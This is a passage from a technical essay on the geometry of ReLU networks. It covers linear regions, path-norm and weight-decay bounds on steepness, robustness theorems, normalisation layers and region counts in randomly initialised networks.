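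This is largely because a fold creases a straight piece of the signal only if the piece passes through ½. If noise lowers the tip of a tooth from 1 to 0.9, the next three folds turn this value into 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8. The straight piece next to the old tip then runs only between 0.8 and 1, so the fourth fold does not crease it. If the noise instead raises the tip above 1, the next fold sets a short stretch around the tip to zero, and no later fold can crease that flat stretch.

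Gradient descent also has trouble finding such weights. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2025) plots the signals inside a small network with standard random starting weights. No signal crosses zero in the first two layers, so these layers add no kinks. A tiny change to the weights would not make one cross, so the gradient of the training error does not steer the weights towards more pieces. A sawtooth with a thousand teeth therefore shows what 34 units can do, but is weak evidence about what ordinary training does with them.

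### Many hyperplanes without steepness

The same folds can also produce a gentle function. Milkert and colleagues describe a known way to approximate the parabola x² between 0 and 1. It starts from the straight line x and subtracts the successive folds with shrinking heights:

x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

Each fold has twice the slope of the one before and a quarter of the weight in the sum, so its contribution to the slope is half as large. After k folds, the sum equals x² at every multiple of 1/2^k and is linear in between, with kinks at the same places as the k-fold sawtooth.

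| Folds | Kinks between 0 and 1, in both functions | Steepest slope of the sawtooth | Steepest slope of the approximate parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 1.875 |
| 6 | 63 | 64 | 1.984 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 2,048 | 1.9995 |

With eleven folds, the two functions change slope at the same 2,047 points, but one is about a thousand times as steep as the other. Adding kinks makes the approximation to the parabola more accurate. Each change of slope gets smaller, and the slope converges to 2x, the slope of the parabola.

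Milkert and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. They structure a network four units wide and d layers deep so that it starts with 2^d pieces, and they tie the heights of the folds together so that the output approaches a smooth function as d grows. If the heights shrink too slowly, the output becomes a fractal. They trained networks with five hidden layers on ten points of the curve x³ and tested them on ten points in between. The lowest error was 0.0000057, compared with 0.00024 for a network of the same size with standard starting weights. For the steeper curve x¹¹, the advantage was about threefold. These small one-dimensional experiments show that a trained network can use many more pieces to follow a smooth curve more closely. When the researchers put the same structure into the classifier of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, its final accuracy was comparable to the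 ordinary version's.

A gentle network of 50,000 units is just as easy to construct for images. Its output is the average squared pixel value of a 28 × 28 image, with each square approximated by 64 straight pieces. One hidden layer does this with 64 units per pixel, or 50,176 in total, which switch on where the pixel passes 0, 1/64, 2/64 and so on. The hyperplanes of the 784 units that switch at 0 lie along faces of the unit cube, and the rest run through its interior. About 1,000 hyperplanes pass through the box of half-side 0.01 around a random image.

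No input in that box changes the output by more than 0.02, because the slope in each pixel is below 2/784. The length of the gradient is at most 0.07 anywhere in the cube. The bump of the same width needs 1,569 units, and its first layer has 784 distinct hyperplanes, all passing through the middle of the box, but its output falls from 1 to 0 between the centre and each corner. The number of hyperplanes near an input therefore does not by itself determine how steep the output is there.

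Hong and Kratsios (2024) prove a related general result in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*. Standard proofs that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function often build networks that match the target with flat steps, joined by steep ramps in narrow strips. A more accurate approximation needs narrower strips and therefore steeper ramps, even if the target changes gently.

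Hong and Kratsios avoid the ramps. With one input, their network joins neighbouring values of the target by straight lines, none steeper than the target at its steepest. With more inputs, they divide each grid cell into pieces whose corners lie on a path that changes one coordinate at a time. The network's slope along any axis is then the difference between the target's values at two neighbouring grid points, divided by the grid spacing, so it cannot exceed the target's steepest slope along that axis. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore no larger than the target's, however accurate the approximation becomes.

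For a target on the unit cube with d inputs and Lipschitz constant L, the theorem guarantees an error of at most d/n with at most 8d(⌈Ln/2⌉ + 1)^d units per layer, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. When L = 1, an error of 0.001 takes at most 4,008 units per layer with one input, and an error of 0.01 takes at most 163,216 with two. The bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and at 784 inputs it is far more units than any real network has. The theorem proves that gentle networks of every size exist, but it doesn't show whether training finds them.

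Large weights don't necessarily make a network steep either, because their effects can cancel. Martinet and Bungert construct networks with four units in the first hidden layer and six in the second. As a parameter η shrinks, some second-layer weights grow like 1/η, but the gradient stays below a fixed bound. Two of the first-layer units are relu(x₁ − 1 + 2ηx₂) and relu(x₁ − 2 + ηx₂). Where both are active, their difference minus 1 equals ηx₂, and the second layer divides this by η to recover x₂. With η = 0.001, this takes a weight of 1,000 and gives a slope of 1.

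The values a network has to match make some steepness unavoidable. If two points are 0.01 apart and have the values 0 and 1, any network that fits both has a slope of at least 100 somewhere between them, however many units it has. Hong and Kratsios show that, for N data points with a single input, a network with two hidden layers of at most 2⌈√N⌉ units each can pass through all the points, run straight between neighbours and stay constant outside them. No function through the same points has a smaller Lipschitz constant. For 10,000 points, each layer needs at most 200 units. An earlier construction with a similar number of parameters also passes through all the points, but Hong and Kratsios note that its Lipschitz constant is large.

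## Theorems on weight regularisation: what small weights do and do not limit

A ReLU network with hand-chosen weights can be arbitrarily steep. Weight decay penalises every weight according to its size, so we need to know how large the weights must be in total to produce a sharp change. We can compute this exactly for one hidden layer and bound it for deeper networks.

### From squared weights to the path norm

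A hidden unit adds a·max(0, w·x + b) to the output. If we multiply w and b by a positive number c and divide a by c, this contribution stays the same, because max(0, cs) = c·max(0, s). But the sum of the squared weights changes from a² + ‖w‖² to a²/c² + c²‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For a unit with a = 100 and ‖w‖ = 1, the sum is 10,001. With c = 10, both a and ‖w‖ become 10, and the sum drops to 200.

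No scaling gives a lower sum than 200. Since (|a| − ‖w‖)² cannot be negative, (a² + ‖w‖²)/2 is at least |a|‖w‖, with equality exactly when |a| = ‖w‖. This product is the length of the unit's jump a·w, the change of slope at its hyperplane, and it does not depend on c. Adding these products over all units gives the path norm P. When every unit has its best scaling, the weight decay penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights is therefore λP. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove this for networks whose biases carry no penalty, by adapting a 2014 proof by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro. At any minimum of the penalised error, every unit has |a| = ‖w‖, since otherwise rescaling it would lower the penalty without changing the fit.

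The path norm P also limits the slope. In each linear region, the gradient is the sum of the jumps a·w of the units that are on, so its length is at most the sum of |a|‖w‖ over those units, which is at most P. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* proves the same limit for infinitely wide layers. Its argument also shows that the limit drops to P/2 when the jumps of all units add up to zero, as they do in the three-unit spike.

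The number of hyperplanes does not appear in this bound. For example, about 15,000 of 50,000 random hyperplanes cross the box of half-side 0.01 around a 784-pixel image. But every image in the box lies within 0.28 of the centre, so the output differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.28P.

The sum P has to be small, though, and small individual weights do not guarantee that. If 50,000 units have 784 input weights and one output weight each, all of size 0.01, then ‖w‖ = 0.28 and P = 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.28 = 140. If all these units point the same way, the slope reaches 140 where they are all on.

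### With one input, the cost is the total change of slope

Savarese and colleagues worked out the least path norm that one hidden layer of any width needs to compute a function f of a single input. It is the larger of two numbers:

- the total change of slope, which adds up the sizes of all changes of slope from far left to far right, and equals ∫|f″(x)|dx for a smooth function;
- |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|, the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the two ends.

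The total change of slope appears because each unit changes the slope by |a|‖w‖ at its kink, so the units' combined path norm must be at least the total change. The second number matters only for functions that are close to a straight line. For example, the function 5x never changes slope, but a ReLU layer has to represent it as 5 relu(x) − 5 relu(−x), which has path norm 10.

A slope that rises from 0 to 100 therefore gives a weight penalty of 100, whether it rises at one kink or in 10,000 steps of 0.01. Having many kinks makes the penalty large only if the slope keeps reversing. The approximate parabola and the sawtooth of the previous section have kinks at the same 2,047 places. When each is written as a single hidden layer on the unit interval, the penalty is 2 for the parabola and about 8.4 million for the sawtooth, whose slope changes by 4,096 at every kink.

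Savarese and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of data points with one input, joining neighbours by straight lines, with suitable slopes at the two ends, achieves the lowest possible path norm, though other functions can achieve it too. Savarese and colleagues also trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with λ = 0.00001. Both networks reached the lowest possible value, 4.35, but with different functions, because a gradual change of slope adds the same penalty as an abrupt one. The penalty therefore does not fix the number of kinks, but a fit with an unnecessary spike between two points would not be a minimum.

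A layer of N + 1 units is enough to reach the minimum penalised error on N training examples, whatever the number of inputs. With 50,000 examples, widening the layer beyond 50,001 units adds hyperplanes but cannot lower that minimum.

### More than one input

*A Function Space View* extends the cost to functions of d inputs, leaving any purely linear part of the function unpenalised. If the function is a finite network and no two units share a hyperplane, the cost is again the sum of |a|‖w‖. For a smooth function that decays to zero at infinity, the cost is computed in three steps. The first applies the Laplacian, which is the sum of the second derivatives in all coordinates, (d + 1)/2 times. The second integrates the result over each hyperplane in input space, which is the Radon transform. The third adds up the absolute values over all hyperplanes and multiplies by 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)). With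 one input, a hyperplane is a point and the Laplacian is f″, so the formula reduces to the total change of slope.

With 783 inputs, the formula uses derivatives of order 784. A localised bump in a single layer therefore needs a large path norm, as the paper's examples show. The three-input bump (1 − r²)² from the previous section, shrunk to radius ε, has a path norm of about 46/ε and a steepest slope of 1.5/ε. That is about 30 units of path norm per unit of slope, compared with 4 for the three-unit wall.

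For a larger odd number of inputs d, the paper makes the bump smoother by raising the power from 2 to (d + 1)/2 + 2, and proves that the weight penalty at radius ε lies between d(d + 5)/ε and 2d(d + 5)/ε. For d = 783, the penalty is at least 617,000/ε, although the steepest slope is only about 17/ε. With one hidden layer, a sharp change needs a far smaller weight penalty as a wall running through the whole input space than as a bump of this kind around one input.

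### What a spike costs in training

For a spike of height h and half-width δ, the slope changes by h/δ, then 2h/δ, then h/δ in absolute value, so the path norm is 4h/δ. With h = 1 and δ = 0.01, the path norm is 400 and the squared weights add up to 800. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty is 0.04.

Suppose the training set has 50,000 examples in ten classes, and a spike corrects one example that the rest of the network gets wrong. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so an even guess among the ten classes has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. Removing that loss entirely lowers the average by 2.3/50,000 = 0.000046, about 1/870 of the penalty. Removing a loss of 20, from a confidently wrong answer, lowers the average by only 0.0004, a hundredth of the penalty. In both cases, deleting the spike would lower the penalised error.

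At a loss of 2.3, correcting one example justifies a path norm of at most 0.46. A spike of height 1 must then have a half-width of at least 8.7. Such a spike is not sharp, since two random images are about 11.4 apart.

The spike could still lower the regularised loss if it corrected enough examples or if the weight decay were weaker. Because it runs along a whole hyperplane, it could correct many examples at once, and correcting about 870 with a loss of 2.3 each would offset the penalty. At λ = 0.0000001 the penalty is 0.00004, and correcting one such example would offset it.

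Weight decay therefore penalises steep slopes but sets no fixed limit on them. The only general cap comes from comparison with a network whose weights are all zero. In a two-class problem with logistic loss, that network has an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and no penalty. The minimum penalised error cannot be higher than this, so at the minimum λP is at most 0.69, and the path norm P is at most about 6,900 when λ = 0.0001. A network with a path norm that large could be very steep, but it would minimise the penalised error only if its better fit to the data offset the larger penalty.

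### Depth makes steepness cheaper

In a deep network, the gradient in a linear region is the product of the weight matrices of all layers, with the rows of units that are off set to zero. The length of this product is at most the product of the matrices' sizes, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let S be the sum of all squared weights and L the number of layers of weights, so that one hidden layer means L = 2. For a fixed S, the product of the sizes is largest when every layer has the same share, S/L. The slope is therefore at most

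(S/L)^(L/2).

The slope of an L-layer ReLU network is at most (S/L)^(L/2), where S is the sum of its squared weights. For L = 2 this bound is S/2, which agrees with the path norm result. To reach a slope s, a network therefore needs S to be at least L·s^(2/L).

| Layers of weights | Least S for slope 100 | Least S for slope 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 65 | 1,390 |
| 5 | 32 | 199 |
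| 10 | 25 | 63 |
| 20 | 32 | 50 |

A chain with one unit per layer and equal weights reaches the bound. For example, a ten-layer chain with nine hidden units has a slope of 100 when each weight is about 1.58. The chain has only one kink, so a network can be steep with hardly any hyperplanes.

Depth also changes which functions weight decay favours. With one hidden layer, a hundred kinks with a slope change of 1 each need the same sum of squared weights, S, as one kink with a change of 100. With ten layers, a chain of slope 1 needs S = 10, so a hundred parallel chains need 1,000, but a single chain of slope 100 needs only about 25. Savarese and colleagues prove in general that, for many deep networks in parallel, the penalty grows only as each network's slope to the power 2/L, where L is the number of layers. In this architecture, weight decay therefore penalises one large change of slope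 less than many small ones with the same total. In a fully connected network the units can share earlier layers, so the comparison may differ. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten points, depth did not appear to change the result, though they call the example anecdotal.

The sawtooth with 1,024 teeth has a path norm of 8.4 million when built in one layer, but a deep network can build it by repeated folding with a small weight penalty. Each fold has weights 1, 1, 2 and −4, whose squares add up to 22, so eleven folds and an output weight of 1 give a sum of squared weights S = 243. At λ = 0.0001 the penalty is 0.012, less than a third of the penalty for the three-unit spike. Small weights therefore do not rule out very fast fluctuation in a deep network, although ordinary training is unlikely to find this sawtooth.

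A bump around a single input, which needs a second hidden layer, also has a finite price. In the construction with 2d first-layer units and one second-layer unit, let the first-layer weights have size p, the second-layer weights size q and the output weight size r. The slope in each coordinate requires pqr = h/δ. The squared weights add up to 2dp² + 2dq² + r², and the best scaling brings this down to

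3(2dh/δ)^(2/3),

if we ignore the biases. For 784 inputs, height 1 and δ = 7.84, the bump that falls to zero at the corners of the box of half-side 0.01, S is about 103 and the penalty 0.005. This is still more than a hundred times the 0.000046 that correcting one example saves. Narrowing the bump to δ = 0.01 raises S to about 8,700 and the penalty to 0.44.

Most networks with a given S are much less steep than the bound (S/L)^(L/2) allows. If S is smaller than L, the bound is below 1 and, for fixed S, shrinks with depth. A ten-layer network with S = 5 cannot have a slope above about 0.03.

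### Networks with the smallest weights can still be fragile

Small weights bound a network's slope, but among networks that fit the data, the one with the smallest weights need not be the most robust to small adversarial changes in the input. Two theorems make this precise for networks with one hidden layer. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-class problems in which gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, minimises a logistic or exponential loss without weight decay.

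With these losses, larger outputs on the correct side always lower the loss, so the weights keep growing. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky proved that the ratios between the weights still converge once the training loss is low enough. They converge to the ratios at a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights and biases while every training example has an output of at least 1 on its correct side. A stationary point need not be the best solution, but training still tends towards small weights for a given margin, which is the smallest output on the correct side across the training examples.

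Vardi and colleagues illustrate the danger with d orthogonal examples. For d = 784, let example i have the value 28 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, with half the examples in each class. We can compare two networks, both with one unit per example and output weights of 1 or −1.

In the robust network, unit i has weights w = 2xᵢ/784 and bias −1. At example i, unit i outputs 1 and every other unit's weighted sum, including the bias, is −1, so the nearest hyperplane is 14 away. No input change shorter than 14 can flip the answer.

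In the network with smaller weights, w is half as long and the bias is 0. Each example still has output 1 or −1, but it now lies exactly on the hyperplanes of all 783 other units. Adding 0.143 to each of the 392 coordinates that belong to the opposite class, a change of length 2.8, switches on 392 units together and changes the output from 1 to −1.

The path norm is 56 for the robust network and 28 for the fragile one. Yet the slope at an example is 0.07 in the robust network, while the fragile network has a slope of 0.71 along the harmful direction. In the fragile network, many hyperplanes lie close to the input because moving them away requires larger weights and biases. These hyperplanes matter here because the jumps in slope across them add up, all pushing the output towards the opposite class.

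The general theorem assumes that all examples have length √d, that each class has at least a fixed share of them, and that any two are nearly at right angles. Specifically, the number of examples m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute value of xᵢ·xⱼ over pairs of distinct examples. Then, at every stationary point and for any width, a single perturbation of length of order √(d/m) flips the network's classification of every training example when it is added to the examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other. A robust network also exists, in which flipping any training example takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. If p stays bounded and m grows in proportion to d, the harmful perturbation stays bounded in length while √d grows.

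The condition allows only a handful of random examples with 784 inputs. Vardi and colleagues therefore also trained networks on random data with 100 to 1,000 inputs and up to d^1.5 examples, which is about 31,600 for d = 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the classification of every example on the margin, which made up at least 92% of all examples. With as many examples as inputs, increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 units, and so the number of hyperplanes eightyfold, left the size of the perturbation almost unchanged.

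The theorem covers only training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove a similar result for new examples and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles, with Gaussian noise around each centre. After training by gradient flow, the network classifies new examples well, but a perturbation much shorter than √d changes its classifications, even though a robust network exists. The perturbation depends only on the distribution of the data, so the same one works for different examples and different trained networks.

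The assumptions are demanding. With noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and two clusters exactly at right angles, the stated condition holds only for networks with more than about 1.4 million inputs. With noise of standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, it can hold for two clusters with 784 inputs. Both theorems are about networks with one hidden layer and perturbations measured by Euclidean length, so they show that small weights do not guarantee robustness, but not how often real networks with small weights lack it.

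### Without weight decay, rarely active units can keep large weights

Even without weight decay, ordinary gradient descent limits the weights in another way. With step size η, it cannot settle at a minimum where the training error, as a function of the weights, has curvature above 2/η in any direction. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies what this implies for networks with one hidden layer and squared error.

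They prove that low curvature bounds a weighted path norm, in which each unit's |a|‖w‖ is multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. This factor contains the square of the share of training examples for which the unit is on, so it is tiny for a unit that is on for very few examples. It is also tiny for a unit that is off for very few, since such a unit acts almost like a linear function. Weight decay, by contrast, counts every unit's |a|‖w‖ in full.

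For inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the factor behaves like (1 − t)^(d+2), where t is the distance of the unit's hyperplane from the centre. With d = 10 and t = 0.5, this is 1/4,096, so a unit can have a path norm of 4,096 and add only 1 to the weighted sum. As d grows, the factor shrinks exponentially, and the number of directions in which a hyperplane can cut off a few examples near the edge grows exponentially.

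Liang and colleagues found such units in trained networks and call the effect neural shattering. They trained 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most 10% of the examples after training, but its weights stayed large. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all units remained active and the weights stayed small. The mean squared error was about 1.105 without weight decay and 0.055 with it. Liang and colleagues call both figures training errors, but they are more likely to be errors against the noiseless function, because an overfitted network should match its noisy labels closely. Weight decay may not account for the whole difference, since the step sizes also differed.

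The same distinction holds in theory. For solutions that are only flat, the gap between training error and error on new data can shrink as slowly as n^(−2/(d+1)) with n examples and d inputs. For solutions that minimise the weight decay objective, the gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/4) for any number of inputs. At these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as many examples with weight decay. With flatness alone, it takes 45 times as many for ten inputs and about 2^50 times as many for a hundred. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and data distributed uniformly in a ball. Liang and colleagues leave deeper networks and other training methods for future work.

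### Fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters

More units mean more hyperplanes, but they can also make a gentler fit possible. Bubeck and Sellke prove a lower bound on steepness in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose that the labels contain noise, which the inputs cannot predict, and that a model with p parameters fits n examples with d inputs so closely that its average squared error is below the noise level by some margin ε. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

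ε√(nd/p).

The inputs are scaled so that their length is about 1. Their distribution must also satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that a function with Lipschitz constant L is rarely far from its average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states the condition as a bound: a deviation of t or more has probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant of the distribution. With c = 1, L = 1 and d = 784, a deviation of 0.1 or more has probability at most 4%.

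The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that a single function fits the noise. For its training error to fall below the noise level, the model has to match part of the random noise in the labels. For a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching enough of it is at most about exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)), because a function with small L varies little, which makes a match unlikely. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. One of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least about ε²nd/(10⁴cL²), and solving for L gives the bound.

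With 50,000 examples and 784 inputs, a model with 50,000 parameters has √(nd/p) = 28. A single hidden layer of 50,000 units has about 39 million parameters, and √(nd/p) falls to about 1. Having d times as many parameters as fitting the data requires therefore makes a smooth fit possible. This goes against the assumption that more hyperplanes make the output fluctuate faster.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the theorem to networks with several outputs and to data from a Markov chain, among other cases, and gives explicit constants. For 50,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, its theorem applies only if the fit beats the noise level by at least 0.69, compared with 0.82 for the original. Both margins are large for labels between −1 and 1. With 50,000 parameters and c = 1, the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is then below 0.04. The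 theorem is therefore a weak numerical limit at this scale, and is more useful as a description of how steepness scales with n, d and p. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* removes the isoperimetry assumption.

The bound implies that a network with too few parameters must fit the data steeply, but having enough parameters does not ensure a gentle fit. Frei and colleagues point out that their fragile networks may have any width, so training can miss the robust solutions available to a large network.

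### Normalisation layers

All the slope bounds above assume that a network only multiplies by its weights and applies ReLUs. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which make the slope depend less directly on the size of the weights. Batch normalisation takes a unit's weighted sum, subtracts its average over a batch of training examples and divides by its standard deviation σ over the batch. It then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift.

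If we make w ten times shorter, σ also becomes ten times smaller, so the normalised result does not change. The squared weights fall by a factor of 100, but the network computes the same function. Weight decay can therefore shrink w indefinitely without making that function change any less sharply.

The slope of the normalised sum is γ‖w‖/σ, so it depends on how much the data vary along w. If ‖w‖ = 1, γ = 1 and the weighted sum has a standard deviation σ of only 0.01 across the batch, the slope is 100. Scaling w down to a norm of 0.001 reduces σ by the same factor, so the slope is still 100. The network can therefore be steep in directions along which the training data hardly vary, and an adversarial search can use these directions.

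Weight decay still limits the slope to some extent if it also acts on γ and on layers without normalisation, which often include the output layer. It affects training too, by shrinking w. The function does not depend on the length of w, so the gradient of the training error with respect to w grows in proportion to 1/‖w‖ as w gets shorter. A gradient descent step with step size η then turns w by an angle proportional to η/‖w‖², so shrinking w acts like a larger step size.

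After training, batch normalisation uses fixed averages and standard deviations. The network is then piecewise linear again, and the bounds in this section hold for the merged weights γw/σ. These can differ greatly in size from the weights that weight decay acted on.

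## Theorems on random networks: many crossings, little change of slope

A deep network with small weights can fold a line a thousand times, but networks do not start out that way. Training begins from random weights, for which we can calculate how many kinks a straight path crosses on average and how much the slope changes along it.

### Along a line, each unit switches about once

A ReLU unit adds a bias b to a weighted sum z of its inputs and switches on or off where z = −b. Along a straight line through input space, a first-layer unit's z is linear, so it crosses −b at most once. A deeper unit's z is piecewise linear and can cross −b many times, as in the last fold of the sawtooth with 1,024 teeth.

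A random bias makes this unlikely. Suppose the graph rises by 0.001 and falls back a thousand times. It crosses each height inside a band 0.001 wide 2,000 times, but a random bias will usually fall outside that band. The total rise and fall is 2, the same as for a graph that climbs steadily by 2. If the bias is uniformly distributed between −5 and 5, and both graphs stay within that range, each has 0.2 crossings on average.

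Hanin and Rolnick turned this reasoning into a theorem. The weights and biases must come from continuous distributions, which rules out exact coincidences, and two constants describe them. C_grad limits the average steepness of z for every unit. C_bias limits the probability density of each bias, given the weights and the other biases. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of kinks on a path is then at most

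(number of units) × (length of the path) × C_grad × C_bias.

For independent random weights of the usual scale, they also prove a lower bound proportional to the number of units. Depth enters only through C_grad.

We can check the earlier count by walking from a 784-pixel image to a random corner of the box of half-side 0.01. The walk has length 0.28, so a unit with standard Gaussian weights changes its z by about 0.22 on average. Biases spread evenly between −100 and 100 have density 1/200, so we expect about 0.22/200 = 0.0011 switches per unit. For 50,000 units that makes 56 switches, which agrees with the earlier count.

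The sawtooth is consistent with the theorem because its signal has a slope of 1,024 before the last fold. Random starting weights keep slopes moderate at every depth. Each weight usually has a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. On average, the ReLUs switch off half of each layer, which halves the squared slope, and the factor of 2 restores it. Hanin and Rolnick's limit on C_grad then grows only with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. This sum is 0.002 for ten layers of 5,000 units and 1 for ten layers of ten units.

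Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, calculated the constant of proportionality for networks with one input. They assume the usual starting weights, Gaussian biases with standard deviation σ, and layers whose width tends to infinity. In this limit, a unit's weighted sums at two nearby inputs are jointly Gaussian. The chance that they have opposite signs is an angle divided by π, as it was for random hyperplanes and pairs of points. Adding up these chances from A to B gives the expected number of switches of a unit in layer ℓ:

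(1/π) [arctan(√2·B/(σ√ℓ)) − arctan(√2·A/(σ√ℓ))].

Over the whole line the bracket equals π, so a unit in any layer switches once on average. Switches in deeper layers are more spread out. Half of the switches in layer ℓ lie within σ√(ℓ/2) of zero, which for σ = 1 is a distance of 1 in the second layer and 5 in the fiftieth.

A kink from one layer can vanish before the output if every unit in the next layer is off there. The chance of this is about one in a thousand for a layer of ten units and approaches zero as the width grows. Kogan and colleagues conclude that the expected number of kinks per unit tends to 1. On this estimate, 50,000 units make about 50,000 kinks along an entire line, whether in one layer or two, although the geometric bound for two layers allows about 625 million.

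The same kind of calculation works for a short walk in a network with many inputs and zero biases. Each layer shrinks the angle between the walk's endpoints by only about 0.2%, so close to 0.55% of the units switch in every layer. Five layers of 10,000 units would therefore have about 275 switches on the walk of length 0.28, the same as the single layer of 50,000 units.

### Regions in a cube and the distance to the nearest boundary

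For several input dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick bound the number of activation regions, the sets of inputs that share an activation pattern. They again require continuous distributions. They also need C_grad to control all powers of the gradient's length, not just its average, and C_bias to control the joint density of any group of biases. If the network has at least as many units as its d inputs, the expected number of regions that meet a cube is at most

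(T × number of units)^d / d!

per unit of the cube's volume, where T depends only on C_grad and C_bias. The cube's side must exceed a minimum length that depends on the same two constants, so the theorem does not cover arbitrarily small boxes.

The proof bounds the number of regions by counting corners. Every region inside the cube has at least one corner, where d surfaces meet, some of which may be faces of the cube. There are about n^d/d! ways to choose d units out of n. On average, each choice produces a limited number of corners per unit volume, and at most 2^d regions touch each corner.

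With T = 1, the formula is roughly the number of regions that a single layer with the same number of units makes in the whole space. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, it gives 96²/2 = 4,608, and Hanin and Rolnick's networks of this size start with about that many regions. The known upper limit for special weights is on the order of 32⁶, about a billion.

The theorem is much weaker for images, because T is raised to the power d. The proof's estimates put a factor of 16 into T, and 16^784 is about 10^944. The bound is therefore informative on lines and low-dimensional slices, but it does not show that deep and shallow random networks have similar counts in all 784 dimensions.

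Setting every bias to zero makes C_bias infinite, so the theorem no longer applies. Hanin and Rolnick prove separately that zero biases cannot increase the total number of regions. They suspect that depth affects the variation in this number between random networks more than it affects the average.

The bound on the boundaries also limits how close they typically lie. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the expected distance from a random input to the nearest boundary is at least

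c / (C_grad × C_bias × number of units),

where c is a positive constant. The idea is to thicken every boundary by a small distance ε on each side. The total area of the boundaries grows in proportion to the number of units, so if ε is a small enough multiple of 1/units, the thickened boundaries fill less than half of the space. A random input then has at least an even chance of lying farther than ε from all of them. For the 50,000 random units with zero bias, where this form of the theorem does not apply, the nearest hyperplane was about 0.000014 away, or 0.7/50,000, which fits the same pattern.

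Hanin and Rolnick describe this distance as a heuristic lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, since two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different classes. How far it falls below the true distance depends on how much the slope differs between neighbouring regions, which a count of regions does not measure. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) mentions a 2022 proposal to replace the exact number of regions with a more robust measure of complexity.

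### How much 275 switches change the slope

Suppose a random network has one hidden layer of k units and zero biases, and its output weights are +1 or −1 at random, independently of the other weights. Each unit that is on adds its jump a·w to the input gradient. When the input has many dimensions, all the jumps have about the same length.

At any input, about half of the k units are on. Their jumps point in unrelated directions, so they add up like the steps of a random walk, and the gradient is about √(k/2) times as long as one jump rather than k/2 times. For 50,000 units, it is about 158 times as long.

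Now move to another input, chosen without reference to the weights, and suppose that a fraction p of all units switches on the way. The gradient gains or loses pk jumps, which also point in unrelated directions, so it changes by about √(pk) jumps. The relative change is

√(pk) / √(k/2) = √(2p).

The width k cancels out. Doubling the number of units doubles the number of hyperplanes on the path, but each jump becomes a smaller part of the slope.

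On the short walk, 275 of the 50,000 units switch, so p = 0.0055. The gradient changes by √275, or 16.6 jumps, which is about 10% of its length of 158. If all 275 jumps had pointed in the same direction, it would have changed by 275 jumps, or 174% of its length. The fourth step of the argument requires something like such alignment, which is extremely unlikely with independent random weights.

The output changes even less. With standard Gaussian weights, its typical size at an image of length 16.2 is √25,000 × 16.2, or about 2,560. The short walk changes it by about 44, or 1.7%. If none of the 275 units had switched, the change would have differed by only about 4, or 0.15% of the output's size, because each unit switches partway through the walk and its switch affects the output only over the short distance that remains.

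Even along a path that crosses thousands of hyperplanes, the gradient turns only about as much as the input does. Two images with independent, uniformly random pixels are about 41 degrees apart as seen from the origin, so 23% of the units, about 11,500, switch between them. By the same calculation, the gradients at the two images are about 40 degrees apart.

### One step along the gradient

A random network can still be very sensitive to a small change of input, if we choose the direction of the change. The typical output of the network above is √(k/2) times the length of x, since each active unit contributes a random amount of about that scale. The gradient's length is √(k/2) times the length of a weight vector, which is √d for standard Gaussian weights. If the slope stays the same, the output reaches zero after a step along the gradient of length

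(output) / (gradient length) ≈ (length of x) / √d.

For the 784-pixel image, the step has length 16.2/28, or 0.58, and changes each pixel by about 0.02. A slightly longer step in the same direction flips the sign of the output. A step of length 0.58 in a random direction changes the output by only about 1/28 of its size.

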